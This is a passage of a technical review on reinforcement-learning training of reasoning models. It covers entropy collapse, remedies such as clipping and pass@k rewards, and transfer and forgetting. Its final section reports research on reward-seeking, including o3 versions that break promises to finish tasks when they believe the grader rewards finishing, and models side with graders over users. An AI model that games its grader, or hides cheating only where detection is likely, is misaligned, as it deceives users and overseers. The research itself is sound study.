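where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, for example, the score is 6% at H = 1, 27% at H = 0.5 and 40% at H = 0. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the formula predicts a ceiling of *b* − *a*, here 40%, however long training continues. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about one point. The constants hardly depended on the algorithm.

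This makes the formula useful for forecasting an ordinary run, but it is weak evidence that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. In these runs, entropy fell and accuracy rose steadily, and a curve with two adjustable constants can often fit the relationship between two such trends even if neither causes the other.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by holding entropy near its starting level while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in a run where entropy collapsed. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, +0.09 on MATH-500 and +0.42 on AIME 2024, whereas a general law of this kind would put all three close to −1. Cui and colleagues' own remedies kept entropy higher and improved the scores, which is also evidence against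 a fixed ceiling.

Jin and colleagues found that training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether it was right. The effect was stronger in runs with lower entropy.

### The few undecided tokens

Entropy varies widely from token to token, which an average over all tokens hides. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Half had an entropy below 0.01, while the top 20% were above 0.67, which is about the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The highest-entropy tokens were often words like "however", "since" and "suppose", which set the direction of the next step. The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and parts of formulas or code.

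They then trained three base models with DAPO, using either all tokens or only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens (%) | AIME 2024, top 20% (%) | AIME 2025, all tokens (%) | AIME 2025, top 20% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens did much worse, partly because a token that already has a probability of 0.999 can hardly be made more likely. That explains why dropping the confident tokens does no harm, but not why it helped the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropping them preserves exploration, since entropy stayed higher when they used only the top 20%. The answers also became longer, by about 2,600 tokens on AIME 2024 for the largest model, which may account for some of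 the gain.

The positions where the next token was most uncertain stayed mostly the same after training. At the end of a run on Qwen3-14B, the base and trained models shared 87% of these positions.

### Clipping, entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The simplest remedy is DAPO's looser upper clip, which lets unlikely tokens in correct answers gain more probability. In Jin and colleagues' tests, raising the upper ε from 0.2 to 0.28 prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Raising the lower ε to 0.28 made the collapse worse, as DAPO's developers had expected when they left it at 0.2. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the two limits.

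Cui and colleagues instead targeted the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, which do most to lower entropy. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), their guide to running the method, gives these accuracies for Qwen2.5 models:

| Method | 7B, average of seven tests (%) | 32B, average of seven tests (%) | 32B, AIME 2024 (%) | 32B, MATH-500 (%) |
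|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Looser upper clip | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

The looser clip improved the averages slightly but lowered the larger model's MATH-500 score by seven points. The covariance methods improved both averages without such a drop.

An entropy bonus adds α × H to the quantity that training maximises. A fixed α rarely works well. Cui and colleagues found the bonus ineffective, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls it insufficient to prevent collapse. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Chen, Qin and colleagues found that an α of 0.005 could ruin the model, and that smaller values still let performance decline later in training. This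 may be because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the bonus also makes the model less certain in the middle of a word or formula, where only one token fits. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by switching the bonus on only when entropy fell below its starting level.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that sampling rollouts at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, only delays the collapse. A KL penalty for drifting from the starting model can preserve variety, but when d'Aliberti and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to match the variety of their own method, it lowered pass@8. The penalty also cannot supply solutions that the starting model hardly ever writes.

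### Learning mainly from wrong answers

When training penalises a likely token in a wrong answer, the other tokens gain probability in proportion to their current probabilities. Penalising A in the earlier example therefore raises B the most, so the model shifts towards the alternatives it already rated most likely. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH using only the model's right answers, only its wrong answers, or both, with the right answers given a tenth of their usual weight.

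| Training | MATH, pass@1 (%) | MATH, pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers at one tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone kept entropy close to the base model's and gave a pass@1 less than one point below GRPO's. Adding the right answers at a low weight closed that gap. The AIME results for pass@256 range only from 13 to 17 of 30 problems, so the losses on MATH are better evidence that reinforcing right answers reduces variety.

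Mu and colleagues confirm that learning only from wrong answers reduces accuracy only slightly. After all three stages of their training, a model trained this way scored 40.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.5% for one that learned from both right and wrong answers. They did not measure variety. Learning only from wrong answers probably requires a base model whose next most likely answers are good, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge when they recommend the method for models with strong prior knowledge.

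### Rewarding a group of answers

Pass@k training gives a reward of 1 to any set of *k* answers that contains at least one right answer. Chen, Qin and colleagues derived the advantage that each answer gets when it shares the results of all possible sets. With 8 rollouts and *k* = 4, the formula gives:

| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO (right / wrong) | Pass@4 training (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
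| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77 / −1.29 | 0 / 0 |

With 5 right answers, every set of 4 answers contains at least one right one, so training on that question no longer changes the model. Training therefore stops reinforcing a solution well before it dominates the model's answers. Entropy stayed high in these runs.

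On a collection of puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@1 of 17.9% with pass@k training, compared with 12.9% with ordinary training. Qwen2.5-32B's pass@1 was slightly lower with pass@k training, at 44.5% against 45.2%, although its pass@k rose from 56.0% to 57.4%. A model that reads images also lost 0.7 points of pass@1. These two small losses conflict with the claim by Chen, Qin and colleagues that the method does not harm pass@1. A further round of ordinary training removed both losses, but it also meant more training overall.

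Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain how pass@1 can fall. If a model solves a question with probability *p*, maximising pass@k multiplies that question's usual update by

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

With *k* = 8, the multiplier is 5.6 for a question the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. The multiplier is never negative, so on any single question, raising pass@1 never lowers pass@k. But all questions share the same parameters, and an update that helps the hard ones can harm the others. When the hard questions have about 90 times the weight, as here, average pass@1 can fall while average pass@k rises.

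### Keeping solutions that differ

Some methods change the reward or advantage to favour rare or different solutions. D'Aliberti and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B and found large gains on individual tasks but no consistent improvement across them. One method, GAPO, nearly tripled the effective number of solutions on a task about choosing ingredients.

A method that rewards rare solutions still depends on the model producing them again. d'Aliberti and colleagues' own method, Re:Max, stores one correct example of each solution the model finds and regularly trains on all stored examples with equal weight, however often the model found each solution. Compared with Dr. GRPO, it raised pass@8 by 90% in relative terms and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. The extra solutions also helped when the researchers removed a colour or ingredient from a task,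 because the model was more likely to have a valid alternative among its answers.

The main comparison reports pass@8 rather than pass@1, so it does not show whether Re:Max lowers accuracy on the first attempt. The method also needs a verifier that can distinguish between solutions, and the largest model trained with it had 3 billion parameters.

### Code, puzzles and writing

Large finished models also repeat answers on tasks other than mathematics. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for eight colourings of each of 128 graphs. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each graph got only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different solutions. The tests did not compare the model with an earlier version, so the repetition could come from any stage of training.

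This uncertainty is greater for creative writing, where no program can check whether a story is right. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that generative AI made writers' individual stories more creative but more similar to one another. D'Aliberti and colleagues cite this study and others that report similar effects on brainstorming and public argument. Doshi and Hauser's experiment predates the reasoning models of late 2024, so it is not evidence of how correctness rewards affect variety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also reduce variety.

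Training on mathematics may also affect other kinds of text. When Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, its entropy also fell on prompts from outside mathematics, though by less. Testing the effect on fiction would require comparing stories written by the same open-weight model before and after such training, with no human-feedback stage in between.

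## How far the training carries beyond the problems it used

Training on mathematics also changes how well a model does other tasks. Whether it helps depends partly on how far a task is from the training problems. The nearest tasks are new problems of the same kind, such as another year's AIME. Other subjects that need reasoning, such as science, programming and planning, are further away. Tasks that pose no reasoning problem, such as obeying a formatting instruction, are the furthest. Transfer means any change in score on these tasks, including a loss.

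### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured all three distances. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with GRPO for 140 steps, rewarding correct answers, and used supervised fine-tuning to train the other on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

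| Test | Base model (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA, medical exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
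| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval, spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both methods brought large gains on new mathematics problems, though contamination is always a concern with Qwen models. An average gain can also hide losses on individual problems. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) points out that a model can no longer solve some problems it could solve earlier in training, even problems of the kind it is training on.

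Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning produced similar gains on GPQA Diamond, about 30 of its 198 questions, though neither copy of the model had trained on multiple-choice science. On programming, reinforcement learning raised the score by 11 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 8.

The largest gain outside mathematics, on ACPBench, is probably the least meaningful. The test is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The base model scored 10.7%, which suggests that it often gave no answer the scoring program could recognise, and both kinds of training fixed that. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO on mathematics raised the model's average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8% to 43.8%. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the score rose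 from 9.2% to 45.7%. That test and two others with low starting scores account for about four fifths of the average gain.

Low starting scores also inflate the Transferability Index, the summary measure that Huan and colleagues use. The index averages the relative gains within a group of tests and divides the result by the average relative gain in mathematics. Their reinforcement-learning model scores +29 on the four tests without a reasoning problem. Nearly 90% of that comes from CoQA, and without CoQA the index would be about +5. The model kept its abilities on these tasks, but there is little sign that training on mathematics improved them.

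### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, by contrast, lowered the scores on all four non-reasoning tests. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in models from other teams. All nine fine-tuned models they list had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The exception was DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, at −7.

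Part of the loss comes from the fine-tuned model's habit of reasoning when a task doesn't need it. When asked to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, it produced "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Huan and colleagues compared each token it wrote with the base model's ranking of possible next tokens and found that 158 had changed rank, versus 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

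But long reasoning can't explain all of the losses. Another copy, fine-tuned on short solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode off, kept 66.1% on MC-TACO but still fell to 41.4% on IFEval.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the methods more fairly by training dozens of models with different settings and looking at the best trade-offs each method could reach. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Open-Reasoner-Zero mathematics problems, on chemistry questions and on tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with fine-tuning. They fell most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a sharp drop in those scores.

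### Why a model's own samples move it less

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's probabilities on the new task. Suppose a model answers a question in three ways, A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and both A and B are right. Dropping C and keeping the balance between the others gives A 0.667 and B 0.333. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is then

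log(1/0.9) = 0.11.

If a teacher's solutions all use B, fine-tuning pushes B towards 1, and the divergence approaches

log(1/0.3) = 1.20.

Both models always answer correctly, but the second has moved eleven times as far from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the closest model that always earns the reward. They call this preference "RL's Razor".

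The proof describes real training only loosely. GRPO can let one correct method crowd out another, which changes the model more than the reward requires. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds, in its own mathematical model, that training preserves the original balance between correct methods only if it includes at least a tiny KL penalty.

Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues are stronger evidence. They first trained a small network to label images of digits as even or odd, counting any even digit as correct for an even image. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In language models it explained 71%. When they fine-tuned the small network on labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

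They also tested a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. On the chemistry questions, they compared four methods:

| | Learns from right answers only | Learns from right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own samples | Little forgetting | Little forgetting (GRPO) |
| Samples from elsewhere | More forgetting (fine-tuning) | More forgetting |

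The source of the samples made a difference, but using wrong answers didn't. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the same 3-billion-parameter model and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than fine-tuning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

### Gentler fine-tuning and more examples

Several later studies argue that fine-tuning did badly because of how researchers ran it. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with a lower learning rate and smaller batches than the settings that gave the best score. The model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than those settings did, a difference of one question out of 97, but retained 9.27 points more on its earlier abilities. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, careful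 fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain with almost no forgetting.

This weakens Huan and colleagues' comparison, because their learning rate for fine-tuning was 50 times their rate for reinforcement learning. It applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, who varied their settings, and to Joshi and colleagues, who did not train on mathematics. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate may also work for the reason Shenfeld and colleagues give, if smaller steps leave the model closer to where it started.

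Training time may matter too. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that fine-tuning on long chains of thought first lowers scores in other subjects and then, with more training, raises them above the starting level. Huan and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes over their data, possibly before scores would have recovered. In the 2026 paper, however, safety got worse as reasoning improved.

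Hou and colleagues object to the amount of data. GRPO had learned from 8 rollouts per problem, while fine-tuning usually gets one correct solution. They enlarged the fine-tuning set in steps:

| Fine-tuning set | Examples | General reasoning compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | about 15,000 | Clearly worse |
| As many correct solutions as GRPO had sampled | about 39,000 | Slightly worse |
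| As many solutions as GRPO had sampled, right or wrong | about 138,000 | About equal |

They attribute the improvement to rare solution methods, which a larger set is more likely to include. But the most useful examples came mainly from the model already trained with GRPO, so this does not replace reinforcement learning. The result fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning causes as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

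The starting model can matter as much as the method. Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 of the problems from Huan and colleagues. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse, so reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. Fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's solutions lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics but lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's on only some, probably because the solutions were closer to Qwen3-14B-Base's own output.

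Cheng and colleagues suggest that the training transfers a preference for certain strategies. One programming problem requires finding places where one piece of text occurs near another. Qwen's base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts. After training on mathematics alone, it used a faster method, binary search, in 11 of 16. Training also raised the model's success rate on BoxNet, a puzzle, from 3.8% to 9.9%. The same preference hurts performance when a task needs a strategy that mathematics training has made rare.

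### Instructions, unanswerable questions, facts and writing

The clearest losses in following instructions come from supervised fine-tuning. Huan and colleagues' fine-tuned model lost 27 points on IFEval, and *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities across several fine-tuned models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left the IFEval score almost unchanged.

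Admitting that a question has no answer is different, because the reward itself discourages it. Suppose one of eight rollouts guesses the right answer, six are wrong and one declines to answer. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the refusal gets −0.38, the same as a wrong answer. If every training problem has an answer, guessing sometimes earns a positive advantage but declining never can.

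*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found, as this predicts, that models more often gave confident answers to unanswerable mathematics problems after ordinary reinforcement learning. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models were worse at declining to answer than the instruction-tuned models behind them, even in mathematics and science. Some expressed doubt in their chain of thought and then gave a definite answer. The comparison includes models trained by fine-tuning, so the reward can't be the only cause. When a fine-tuned model called s1.1 had up to 4,096 tokens to reason instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it declined unanswerable questions no more often on one test and less often on another.

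Factual accuracy is harder to judge from these experiments. On HaluEval, a model classifies texts by whether they contain made-up content, so random guessing should score about 50%. The fine-tuned model's 2.3% therefore mostly reflects answers in the wrong form and is a poor measure of its factual knowledge. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 35.7% to 40.7%, which is still below guessing.

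There is less evidence on writing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's low AlpacaEval score shows that correctness rewards did little to improve its responses to open-ended requests, but not that they made its writing worse.

### Adding other subjects

Adding another subject to the training mainly improves that subject. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems, and Qwen's programming scores improved, but its scores in other subjects did not all rise. A much broader mixture may have wider benefits. Huan and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner, which was trained from the same Qwen base model by reinforcement learning on a collection that included chemistry and business. Its index for other kinds of reasoning was +263, compared with +80 for training on mathematics alone. The index divides by the gain in mathematics, so a smaller gain there would also raise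 it. Fine-tuning on the same collection still gave an index of −57 on non-reasoning tasks.

Small additions to the training data can reduce specific losses of ability. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, making 10% of the training problems unanswerable taught models to recognise such problems with little loss of accuracy on answerable ones. When 50% were unanswerable, accuracy on answerable problems could fall.

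Reinforcement learning can also train factual recall directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) rewarded correct answers to factual questions, with no chain of thought, and recall improved on questions outside the training set. The method worked poorly when the model started with almost no right answers, a problem reinforcement learning also has on hard mathematics.

### Learning to please the grader

Training could also teach reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards and providing it, which is more general than any solution method. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that decides not to fake a test result because the grader would probably detect it is seeking reward but not hacking it. Its behaviour looks right, but would change if it expected the grader to miss the fake.

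Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a run that trained its abilities without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

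| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty accounted for most of the gap. On 14 programming tests, later versions also sided more with the grader over users or developers on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. This suggests the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular, and not just to any stated preference.

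Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen reward-seeking, because working out what the grader prefers earns a high score in many environments. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, with enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it starts out very rare. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. In its simulations, traits that tended to occur in rewarded answers became more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring these selection pressures.

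Suppose there are ten kinds of task, each with its own trick for earning reward. If the total amount of training is fixed, each trick can earn reward in only a tenth of the attempts, while working out what the grader checks can earn it in all of them. Understanding the task and doing it properly can also earn reward in all of them, so variety favours reward-seeking over honest work only if the grader sometimes rewards something the developers didn't intend. If the toy model's prediction holds for real training, broad training could improve transfer between subjects and also strengthen reward-seeking wherever the graders are flawed.

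Outsiders can't repeat the o3 results on the same versions because the model is closed, but Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat for reward. This shows that training a model to cheat makes it much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't show what ordinary training on correct answers does.

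Olmo 3 allows that comparison because the Allen Institute published versions from before and after RLVR. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a course on AI safety research, repeated the method on both versions and found no such effect. One course project can't rule out the effect, and reward-seeking may appear only in more capable models or after much longer training.
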